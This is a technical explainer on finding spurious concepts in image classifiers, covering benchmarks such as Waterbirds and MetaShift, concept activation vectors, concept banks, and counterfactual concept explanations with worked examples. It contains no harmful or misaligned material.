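# Finding a spurious concept in a concept bank and retraining an image classifier around it

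## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Engineers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels on a set of pictures. This training doesn't specify which part of the picture the prediction should depend on. If most of the cats in the training pictures lie on beds, the network can classify most of them correctly by responding to the bed, but it will then tend to misclassify a dog on a bed or a cat on a desk. One family of methods searches a concept bank, a library of visual properties that a person can name ("bed", "stripes", "greenness"), for the property the network is wrongly relying on, then retrains the classifier on pictures in which that property no longer predicts the class.

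In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) call an attribute spurious when it has no causal bearing on the true label but correlates with the label in the training data because of biased or unbalanced sampling. In their example, beds correlate with the label "cat" only because so many of the cats were photographed in bedrooms. In practice, they use a looser test and look for attributes that correlate with the label in some parts of the data but not in others. This test needs exceptions in the data, because if every cat in the training set lay on a bed, the pictures couldn't show whether "cat" refers to the animal or the bed.

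### Why ordinary training picks up the bed

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i),$$

where the loss ℓ measures how far the network's output for image x_i lies from the label y_i. Every image has the same weight. A property that gives the right answer on 95 images in 100 therefore removes most of the loss, and the five exceptions add little to it.

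This explains why a shortcut helps, but not why a network would rely on the bed rather than the cat, which would help even more. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the usual explanation, which is that deep networks have a "simplicity bias". When several patterns fit the labels, training tends to find the easy one first. A large patch of blue water is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a beak. But Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, still describe the understanding of such shortcuts as incomplete.

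The effect also appears in datasets that were not built to show it. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, report on networks that had to tell melanoma from benign skin lesions with a black box covering the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. The networks reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 71.1%, against 86.3% with the whole picture. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion, so guessing gives 50%. Also replacing the background with the average of the training images lowered the score to 59.8%, which shows that much of the information the networks had used was in the skin and clutter around the lesion.

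### Waterbirds, and what an average hides

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the test set that has become standard for measuring reliance on spurious correlations. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In this literature, a group is the set of images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water.

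| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

On the training set this classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, without ever looking at a bird. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where a model does worst,

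$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{group } g\big),$$

and here it is 0%. The same figures show how little ordinary training has to gain from fixing this. Getting all 56 waterbirds on land right would raise the average by 1.2 percentage points, and a change that did so at the cost of 57 landbirds on land would lower it.

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. On this set, the background-only classifier would have a raw average accuracy of 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which brings the average back to 95%.

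Real networks fall between a classifier that uses only the background and one that reliably recognizes the birds. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group after one pass through the data, close to what it would score using the background alone. After 300 passes it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. By then it classified practically every training image in all four groups correctly, so it had fitted the 56 exceptions without learning a rule that generalized to new ones.

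The baseline also varies between papers. With ordinary training, Wu and colleagues got 63.7% on the worst group, while Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, got 72.6% with settings tuned for the worst group. Because these baselines differ by 8.9 points, a method's gain is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper. Differences of about a point between methods deserve little weight, since one point in a test group of 642 is about six birds, and Hill and colleagues note that some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong.

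### The other test sets

Liang and Zou (2022) built MetaShift from an existing collection of annotated photographs, grouping the images of each class by what else appears in them. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, the training cats appear with sofas (231 images) or beds (380), the training dogs appear with benches (145) or bicycles (367), and the test images show only cats and dogs with shelves. In Liang and Zou's own cat-and-dog task, an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy on dogs with shelves fell from 84.4% to 24.0% as they chose training dogs from contexts increasingly different from shelves.

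CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The correlation is lopsided, since 98% of the men are not blond but neither are three-quarters of the women, so a classifier using gender alone would never predict blond hair.

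The ISIC test uses close-up photographs of skin lesions in which Bissoto and colleagues marked seven artefacts by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. They made "trap sets", in which the correlations between artefacts and malignancy in the training images are reversed in the test images. A network that relies on the artefacts ranks the test lesions backwards, so its AUROC can fall below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues measured 36.4% for ordinary training. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) reports 58% for ordinary training on a strong trap set, so scores on this test can't be compared between papers either.

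FMoW contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, such as shopping malls and airports. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of FMoW, tests a model on images from later years than the training images and scores it on the worst of five world regions. A group here is therefore just a region. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the worst region was generally Africa, which has 1,582 training images in the split of Wu and colleagues, compared with 34,816 for Europe. The data come with no known spurious attribute, so a concept that a method flags can't be checked against one.

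### Four methods that recur

Giving every training image a group label requires someone to identify the spurious attribute and then mark which images have it. A method's practical usefulness depends largely on how much it needs these labels.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, and it needs a group label on every training image. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes, then trains a second network on data in which the training images the first one got wrong are repeated many times. It needs group labels only on a smaller validation set, to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with these labels and 62.5% without them.

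Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends random pairs of training images pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with λ between 0 and 1. It uses no group labels at all.

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) needs concept labels on the training images but no group labels. Some later versions don't need concept labels either. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one that gets its concepts from a language model and its scores from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and cautions that such scores are only as reliable as CLIP.

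### What a name adds

Two experiments suggest that a remedy should target group proportions more than particular difficult images. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image their first network misclassified with a random image from the same group, the second network's worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. Hill and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on images held out from its training. This tended to help the worst group only when those images were better balanced across groups than the training set. The pattern was the same for an older convolutional network and a newer transformer.

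That balance is hard to reach without knowing the groups. Just Train Twice partly succeeds. Its set of misclassified Waterbirds images contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group that most needed improvement, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The set also has no description, so a person has to guess what the images have in common. Heat maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a prediction, are similarly ambiguous. Wu and colleagues point out that a highlighted area of bedding may have mattered because of its whiteness, its wrinkles or the pillow on it.

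If the output is the word "bed", a developer can immediately judge whether a classifier should use beds to identify cats. The MetaShift training set has no images of dogs with beds, so reweighting can't correct for their absence, but a developer who knows the spurious concept is "bed" can add beds to the pictures of dogs.

This approach requires that the spurious property have a name and that the bank contain it or a closely related concept. Arefin and colleagues object that methods of this kind need annotations of potential spurious features, which limits where people can apply them. Skin images may be a hard case. Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between their seven artefacts and malignancy in the original data, and they suspect that the real sources of bias include slight differences in equipment or procedure that a network can exploit but a person can't see.

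### The procedure in outline

The methods differ in the details, and some skip or merge a step, but the general course is this:

1. Assemble a concept bank, in which each concept comes with example images or a text description.
2. For each concept, find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the concept from images without it (the concept activation vector).
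3. Score each concept for its part in a class's errors, or for how unstable its influence is across the data.
4. Select the concepts to treat as spurious, by the score or by human judgement.
5. Rebalance the training data so that the selected concepts no longer predict the class. For "bed" and "cat", this can mean blending beds into pictures of dogs, giving more weight to cats without beds or drawing them more often, or generating new images.
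6. Retrain the network on the rebalanced data. Some methods then go back to the scoring step, because a network that can no longer use the bed may come to depend on the curtains.

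## Building a concept bank and finding its concepts inside the model

A classifier represents a picture internally as a list of unlabelled numbers, so a concept's name isn't enough to locate it there. Developers use the example images or text in a concept bank to find which pattern in those numbers corresponds to a concept such as "bed". They can use the same bank with any number of classifiers, but they have to repeat the search for each one because the pattern for "bed" differs between classifiers.

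Three concept banks recur in work on spurious concepts. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) built a bank to explain a model's individual mistakes. Wu and colleagues built a larger one for DISC (Discover and Cure). In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) extended the DISC bank for CBDebug, their method of correcting concept bottleneck models.

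| | Abid and colleagues | Wu and colleagues (DISC) | Enouen and Galhotra (CBDebug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 170 | 224, in six categories | The DISC names plus a list for each dataset |
| Images | Photographs, many from the BRODEN collection | 200 generated images per name | The DISC images, used only to alter training data |
| Source of each direction | 100 images with the concept, 100 without | 150 images with the concept, 150 without | The text of the name, through CLIP |
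| Selection | Accuracy of at least 0.7 on held-out images, which 168 concepts reached | Choice of categories, then a relevance filter | Some pruning by hand |

### Choosing the names

Abid and colleagues chose general concepts: objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). The DISC list overlaps heavily with theirs and adds many textures, such as "braided", "honeycombed" and "potholed". It also adds "bamboo", "forest", "lake" and "sea", which are the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so the bank already contains the spurious concepts in that test. Whether or not Wu and colleagues chose them with Waterbirds in mind, a developer with a new dataset can't count on the bank containing the spurious concepts in it.

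DISC uses its concept bank as a list of candidate spurious concepts. In CBDebug, the classifier also makes its predictions from the concepts in the bank, so the bank needs concepts that distinguish the classes. Enouen and Galhotra point to earlier work in which none of the DISC concept names separated waterbirds from landbirds well. A bottleneck model limited to such names would contain only spurious concepts, and if a user removed them all, the model would have no concepts left to predict from.

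For Waterbirds they therefore add attributes from CUB, a collection of annotated bird photographs, such as "curved beak", "olive crown" and "duck-like body". For ISIC they add eight clinical terms, such as "blue-white veil" and "atypical pigment network". For MetaShift and CelebA they ask the language model GPT-4o for the important visual features of each class. Its answers include "floppy ears" and "slit pupils" for the animals and "warm, yellow tones" for hair. They then remove "cat" and "dog" from the MetaShift bank and background concepts from the new lists by hand. GPT-4o is used here to add legitimate features, while the possible spurious concepts still come mainly from DISC.

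### Which part of the bank to search

Wu and colleagues choose which categories of the bank to search for each dataset. They use all six (colour, texture, nature, city, household and others) for MetaShift, and colour, texture and nature for Waterbirds. They add city to those three for FMoW's satellite images, and use only colour and texture for ISIC. Limiting the categories saves computation and keeps the later blending step from producing absurd pictures, such as an animal mixed into a satellite image.

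Enouen and Galhotra object that choosing categories requires knowledge of the classification task, so they search all the names, except on ISIC, where they too keep only the textures. Writing a list of bird attributes or clinical terms takes much more knowledge of the task than selecting the category "nature".

The objection is still partly valid, especially for Waterbirds. The three chosen categories contain fewer than half of the names, and they leave out "bird" and "beak", which a method might otherwise flag by mistake. A correct flag on Waterbirds is therefore less impressive than one on MetaShift, where the method can choose from the whole bank. On ISIC, Wu and colleagues excluded the category containing the concept "hair", even though hair is one of the seven known artefacts. That concept might not have helped much, though, because its generated images presumably show heads of hair.

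Wu and colleagues reply that anyone who applies a classifier knows roughly what its pictures contain, and that picking categories takes little labour. They also suggest automating the choice by running an image-recognition model over the dataset and keeping the concepts it finds. That would remove the labour but work badly for artefacts in skin images that the recognition model had never learned.

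### From images to a direction

To find a concept inside a network, developers first choose a layer. The network up to that layer turns an image x into a list of m numbers, b(x), and the rest turns those numbers into class scores. Both DISC and the 2022 method use the last layer before the class scores. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, this layer outputs 512 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

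The next step follows a procedure that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A linear support vector machine looks for the plane that separates the points with the concept from the points without it and leaves the widest possible gap between them. If h_j is the point for example image j, and s_j is +1 for an image with the concept and −1 for one without, it solves

$$\min_{w,\beta}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+K\sum_j\max\big(0,\;1-s_j(w\cdot h_j+\beta)\big).$$

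Making w shorter widens the gap. The sum adds a penalty for every point that lies inside the gap or on the wrong side of the plane, and the constant K sets how heavy the penalty is. The concept activation vector is the normal to the plane, scaled to length 1, and the signed distance from the plane serves as the image's score for the concept:

$$c=\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad \varphi=\frac{\beta}{\|w\|},\qquad d(x)=c\cdot b(x)+\varphi.$$

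A positive score means that the image lies on the side of the examples with the concept.

Suppose that the layer had only two numbers. Two images with the concept lie at (5, 4) and (6, 5), and two without it at (1, 1) and (0, 2). The widest gap runs between (5, 4) and (1, 1), which are 5 units apart, so the vector is

$$c=\frac{(5-1,\;4-1)}{5}=(0.8,\;0.6).$$

The plane, which in two dimensions is a line, passes through the midpoint (3, 2.5), so φ = −(0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2.5) = −3.9. A new image at (4, 1) scores 3.2 + 0.6 − 3.9 = −0.1, just below zero, so it is classed as lacking the concept. An image at (1, 6) scores 0.8 + 3.6 − 3.9 = +0.5, so it is classed as having it. Moving the image at (4, 1) one unit along the vector, to (4.8, 1.6), raises its score by 1, to 0.9.

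Abid and colleagues examine a network that has already been trained, so they fit each concept vector once. DISC changes the network during training, so a vector fitted earlier may no longer suit it. Wu and colleagues therefore refit the vectors as training proceeds, and they list the extra computation among the method's limitations.

### Discarding concepts that the network does not represent

A support vector machine returns a direction even if nothing in the network corresponds to the concept, so Abid and colleagues held back some of the images and measured how often the separating plane put them on the correct side. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. They dropped every concept below 0.7, a threshold they chose because it worked well in practice.

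For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, only "mouse" (0.68) and "awning" (0.66) failed. "Bag" and "flag" narrowly passed at 0.70, while "cat", "motorbike" and "polka dots" reached 1.00. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each test used 50 images. If so, "mouse" and "bag" differ by one image. "Bed" passed at 0.77, so its plane misclassifies nearly a quarter of the test images.

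Passing the check shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the classifier uses it. A network can represent stripes well and still give them no weight when telling cats from dogs.

### How the example images shape the vector

The held-out images also come from the same source as the images used to fit the plane, so the check can't detect a bias that both share. Wu and colleagues noticed such a bias in BRODEN, where photographs of trees often contain people, such as hikers.

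In the two-number example, suppose the concept is "tree", the first number rises with foliage and the second rises with people. The two positive images, at (5, 4) and (6, 5), then show hikers among trees, and the vector (0.8, 0.6) is partly a vector for people. The image at (1, 6), a crowd with almost no foliage, scored +0.5 and counts as a tree, while the image at (4, 1), a tree on its own, scored −0.1 and doesn't. Positive photographs without hikers, say at (5, 1) and (6, 2), would have given the vector (1, 0) and scores of −2 for the crowd and +1 for the lone tree. More photographs of hikers among trees would never reveal the mistake. "Tree" has an accuracy of 0.98 in the 2022 bank, but its vector could still be partly one for people.

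Wu and colleagues generate pictures of each concept instead of using photographs. They prompt Stable Diffusion v1-4, a text-to-image generator, with the concept's name or its plural. They found that people appear much less often in the generated pictures of trees than in photographs, though they give no count. They also argue that a generator is less likely to have severe spurious correlations for simple concepts because it was trained on far more data. But a larger collection of pictures can repeat the same habits of photographers, and they acknowledge that the generator's biases may limit the method. A one-word prompt also doesn't specify which meaning of "mouse", "palm" or "coach" to draw.

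The main advantage of generated images is that they are easy to produce. Wu and colleagues' published code can generate 200 images for any name a user adds, and the user can discard the bad ones. Generated images match real medical images less well. Enouen and Galhotra therefore mix fewer of them into the training data on ISIC than on other datasets, to avoid shifting the data away from real lesion photographs.

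When Abid and colleagues examined a classifier of 114 skin conditions, they made the positive images for five concepts, including motion blur and contrast, by distorting photographs with software. For "zoom," they cropped photographs to a quarter of their height and width. Software like this changes one property and leaves the rest of the scene alone, so it doesn't introduce unrelated objects such as hikers, but it can't produce positive images for an object such as a bed.

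The direction also depends on the images without the concept (the negatives), which Wu and colleagues draw at random from the rest of the bank. The negatives for "tree" are then mostly things like sofas, buses and stripes, so a direction for "green and outdoors" would separate them from trees nearly as well as a direction for trees would. They suggest that pictures of grass and flowers would make better negatives, but they kept the random ones for simplicity.

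The number of images used to fit a concept vector affects its accuracy. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, fitted vectors for 468 BRODEN concepts in ResNet-18 from ten positive and ten negative images each, and on average the planes classified only 68.9% of the remaining images correctly. Abid and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of images, and with 100 per concept, most concepts exceeded 0.7. However, they used 25 pairs of images for most of their skin concepts, and ten for skin hair, and a dermatologist found the resulting explanations plausible. The two findings may be compatible, since heavy blur is presumably easier to detect than an awning. Plausibility is also a weaker test than accuracy on new images.

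The 2022 bank contains both "door frame", with an accuracy of 0.96, and "doorframe", with 0.86. These appear to be the same concept, which suggests that much depends on the particular photographs used. However, the accuracies measure how well a vector separates images, not how much its direction would change with different images.

### Overlapping directions

Even with good images, the vectors for different concepts overlap. Moving an image one unit along the vector c_i changes its score for concept j by c_i · c_j, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the example, the "tree" vector (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.6 with a pure "people" vector (0, 1), so moving an image one unit along "tree" also raises its "people" score by 0.6.

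On skin photographs, the method of Abid and colleagues sometimes gave "water" or "ashcan" as the reason for a mistake. They suggest that the vectors for these concepts may lie close to those of skin textures missing from the bank. They leave it to the user to discard such explanations. Common sense is enough to rule out an ashcan in a photograph of a forearm, but it helps much less in choosing between "bed", "pillow" and "bedclothes". The overlap between concepts is also useful, because a related concept will often score highly when the bank lacks the one that caused the mistake.

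### Vectors from text

With a vision-language model, researchers can define a concept in words instead of example images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. The text vector for "curved beak" can therefore be used as a direction for scoring images. Enouen and Galhotra use CLIP as the image encoder of their text-based classifier, so they can add hundreds of bird attributes without collecting example images for them.

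A ResNet trained separately has its own space, in which CLIP's text vectors have no meaning. Huang and colleagues get round this with a shared pool R of 1,000 "probe" images. For each probe image x, they compute CLIP's cosine similarity a(x) between the image and the description of the concept. They then train a vector v so that its cosine similarity with the classifier's representation f(x) of the same image comes as close as possible to a(x):

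$$L(v)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\big(\cos(v,f(x))-a(x)\big)^2.$$

CLIP and the classifier stay fixed, and only v changes. For each concept, half of the probe images are the ones CLIP matches best with the description, and half are the ones it matches worst. This worked better than choosing the images at random.

In this simple form the text made things slightly worse. For ResNet-18, accuracy on new images was 67.2%, against 68.9% for ordinary vectors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scale, since similarities in the two models have different means and spreads. They correct for it by matching the two distributions:

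$$\tilde a(x)=\frac{a(x)-\mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_f+\mu_f,$$

where μ_f and σ_f are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between pairs of probe images in the classifier's space. If CLIP's similarities had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the classifier's had 0.50 and 0.10, a CLIP value of 0.24 would become 0.70, which is again two standard deviations above the mean.

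This correction raised accuracy to 74.9%, and averaging over several phrasings of each description raised it to 76.4%. Huang and colleagues then gave more weight to probe images whose similarity to the positive examples varied least, and reached 77.5%. The gain was smaller for a vision transformer (ViT-B), from 65.4% to 70.5%.

The method can train vectors without labelled images, which is how Huang and colleagues present it, but in these tests they combined the text with the usual ten positive and ten negative images. The results therefore show how much text adds to a small set of images, not how well text works alone. A vector trained to imitate CLIP will also reproduce CLIP's confusions, so if CLIP matches sofas with the word "bed", the vector will too.

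### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

Anyone who writes a bank by hand may include names that the network doesn't represent, and may miss patterns that it does. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order of work. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts CLIP's representation a of an image into a much longer list z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then reconstructs a from that list:

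$$z=\max(0,\,W_E^{\top}a),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}z,\qquad \text{loss}=\|\hat a-a\|^2+\lambda\sum_k|z_k|.$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the sum pushes most of the numbers in z to zero. Each entry z_k, called a unit, has its own vector p_k in W_D, and the reconstruction adds up these vectors, each weighted by its entry. So p_k serves as a concept activation vector and z_k as the concept's score, though nobody has supplied a name or label. Rao and colleagues train the autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and reuse the same units for several classification tasks.

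To name a unit, they compare p_k with CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and choose the closest word. In their user study, people usually saw a common theme in the images that most strongly activated a unit if its vector was close to the word's, but often saw none if the match was poor. Some labels in such a bank therefore describe nothing a person would recognise.

Units can also only be given names that are in the vocabulary. Two units were both named "bridge" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the word list, which gave each unit the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A developer who saw "lisbon" in a list of suspects might dismiss it. If the concepts of interest are known in advance, discovery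 has no clear advantage over querying CLIP with their names. When Rao and colleagues compared the two methods against labelled scene attributes, their units got an overlap score of 18.3 and direct querying got 22.0.

The names can still be accurate enough to use. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds whose training images show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. The classifier used five of the discovered concepts per class. When they kept only the bird-related concepts, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water. Because the training set has no exceptions, a method can't learn from it that the background is spurious, but a person reading the names can tell. Arefin and colleagues, by contrast, learn concepts from the images without naming them.

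Matching units to words this way depends on CLIP's text encoder. For other networks, a person can look at the images that activate a unit most and label the unit manually. *BlueGlass* (2025) does this for Grounding DINO, an object detector. One unit responded to hands, and the detector sometimes reported a knife or a mobile phone near a hand even when the object was absent or hard to see. The evidence consists of example images, so *BlueGlass* presents the hand only as a possible shortcut.

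*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also automates the search for concepts that may be spurious. It extracts concepts from a vision transformer and links them in a graph that shows how they relate inside the model. It then compares how much the model relies on a concept to recognise a class with how often that concept appears in unbiased images of the class. If the model relies on a concept, the method counts it as causal when it usually appears in those images and spurious when it rarely does. The method needs no annotations, but it does need images without the training set's bias, such as pictures of cats elsewhere for a classifier trained on cats on beds.

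## Scoring concepts by how to undo the model's errors

Most concepts in a bank have nothing to do with a given classifier's mistakes. Abid and colleagues built their bank for Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations (CCE), a method for finding the relevant ones. CCE takes a misclassified image and searches for a small change in concepts, such as more snow or less blur, that would correct the prediction. It needs the image, its true label and access to the network's internals, but not the training data.

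### Searching for a correction

The change happens in the network's internal representation, so nobody edits the picture. With b(x) and the concept vectors c_i as before, and t for the part of the network that turns b(x) into class scores, CCE adds a weighted sum of concept vectors to b(x) and looks for the weights w that solve

$$\min_{w}\;\ell_{\text{CE}}\Big(y,\;t\big(b(x)+\textstyle\sum_i w_i\tilde c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\|w\|_1+\beta\|w\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i^{\min}\le w_i\le w_i^{\max}.$$

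The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y, which falls as that probability rises. The L1 penalty, α times the sum of the absolute weights, grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a concept that lowers the cross-entropy too little gets a weight of exactly zero. The L2 penalty, scaled by β, discourages large weights. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

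The tilde marks a rescaled vector. Scores for different concepts have different ranges, so CCE multiplies each vector by d_i^max, the highest score for that concept among the images used to learn it. One unit of "snow" is then the largest amount of snow in those images.

The limits on the weights keep the change realistic. If d_i(x) is the image's own score for concept i, the upper limit is

$$w_i^{\max}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d_i(x)>\kappa_i,\\[4pt]\dfrac{d_i^{\max}-d_i(x)}{d_i^{\max}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

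Abid and colleagues normally set κ_i to 0. An image with a positive score then counts as already having the concept, and CCE can't add more of it. Otherwise CCE can add the concept until the score reaches the maximum. The lower limit restricts removal. It is 0 for a concept that the image lacks. For other concepts, with the scaling above, it is (d_i^min − d_i(x))/d_i^max, which stops the score from falling below the lowest one observed, d_i^min. The published formula has d_i^min in the denominator, probably by mistake, since that would make the lower limit positive.

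CCE finds the weights by projected gradient descent:

1. Compute the prediction for the changed representation, and the total loss.
2. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Reset any weight that has gone past a limit to that limit.
4. Repeat until the weights settle.

This takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one ordinary processor.

Suppose a model's training images show dogs only in snow, and it classifies a dog on a lawn as a cat. The maximum snow score is 2 and this image scores −0.5, so the upper limit on the snow weight is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and the lower limit is 0. Suppose also that there are only two classes, that the model gives "dog" a probability of 20%, and that each unit of snow weight raises the log-odds of "dog" by 3. The log-odds start at ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. With a snow weight of 1.25, they reach −1.39 + 3.75 = 2.36, a probability of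 91%. A larger weight would still lower the total loss, so the weight ends at its upper limit.

If the bank also contains "sand", which raises the log-odds by only 1 per unit, its weight ends at zero. Once snow has been added, sand would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.09 per unit, less than the L1 penalty of 0.10 per unit.

### Reading the weights

A positive weight means that adding the concept would make the true class more likely, and a negative weight means that removing it would. The weight of +1.25 suggests that the model treats snow as evidence for "dog". If the same model mistook a cat in snow for a dog, snow should get a negative weight, so the same fault can produce a weight of either sign, depending on the mistake.

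A large weight doesn't show that a concept is spurious. When a network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog, CCE gave "stripes" a large positive weight, and stripes are a good reason to classify an animal as a zebra. A person still has to decide which concepts the classifier should use.

Abid and colleagues illustrate the limits with a model trained on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds. For a misclassified image of a dog near water, a simpler version of the method without limits proposes adding both a bed and water. With the limits, the score for water drops and the proposal to add a bed remains. They support this with a handful of pictures rather than a measurement. The limits also depend on the concept detectors being right. The detector for "bed" is rather inaccurate, and whenever it reports a bed that isn't there, CCE can't propose adding one.

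### Tests with planted correlations

To test whether CCE identifies the right concept, Abid and colleagues trained 20 models with a known fault. Each model learned to classify cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants from 750 photographs in which one of the animals always appeared with a planted concept, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. They ran CCE on 50 misclassified images of that animal without the planted concept, and counted how often that concept was among CCE's top three.

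| Method | Planted concept in top three | Median rank, averaged over models |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| Testing concepts one at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a control model | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Concept sensitivity from the gradient | 0.3% | 76.5 |

CCE clearly works here, but its joint search adds little to testing concepts one at a time. The simpler version adds one full unit of each concept separately and records the change in probability. It did better than CCE in seven of the 20 scenarios, worse in six and equally well in seven. Its average is lower mostly because of one scenario, dogs with chairs, where it scored 36% and CCE scored 98%. Without that scenario, it averages 93.6% and CCE averages 94.3%.

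The comparison with CoCoX, an earlier method that also explains predictions by changing concepts, is weak evidence because Abid and colleagues tested only their own approximation of it. The CoCoX code repository didn't contain the algorithm, and the paper didn't give its settings. The gradient method's score is oddly low. This method measures the effect of a very small step along each vector, and with only one linear layer left in the network, it should rank concepts roughly as the one-at-a-time test does, apart from the scaling.

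The control model saw the animals in random settings, with no planted correlation. CCE still put "water" in the top three for 66% of its misclassified birds, and "horse" for 50% of its misclassified dogs. Birds and water may simply go together in the photographs, in which case the control model had picked up a real correlation. (The control results for the individual scenarios average 6.7%, not the 4% in the summary.)

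The conditions were also favourable because Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The concept vectors therefore came from the same representation that the faulty models used, and the planted fault could only be in the layer directly after it.

In a harder version of the test, only some of the target animal's training images showed the planted concept. CCE identified the concept in most scenarios once about 20% of those images showed it. At that level, four-fifths of the training images of dogs have no snow, so it is less obvious that missing snow explains a mistake.

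Abid and colleagues also deleted the planted concept from the bank. For dogs with beds, the five highest-ranked concepts were then "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". Most people would guess the bed from these. For dogs with snow, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". Few developers would guess snow from that list, although Abid and colleagues say that the list contains hints of the missing concept in almost all scenarios.

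### From single images to a class

One misclassified dog might be blurry or half hidden, so a developer who wants to know what is wrong with the class "dog" has to combine many mistakes. The simplest way is to count how often each concept reaches the top three, or to average its rank. CCE also has a batch mode, which looks for one set of weights that corrects N images together:

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_{\text{CE}}\Big(y_j,\;t\big(b(x_j)+\textstyle\sum_i w_i\tilde c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\|w\|_1+\beta\|w\|_2.$$

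Each shared limit is the average of the limits for the individual images. If six of ten misclassified dogs have an upper snow limit of 1.25 and the other four have a limit of 0 because they are already in snow, the shared limit is 0.75. Averaging therefore loosens the rule against adding a concept that is already present, since more snow can now be added to those four images.

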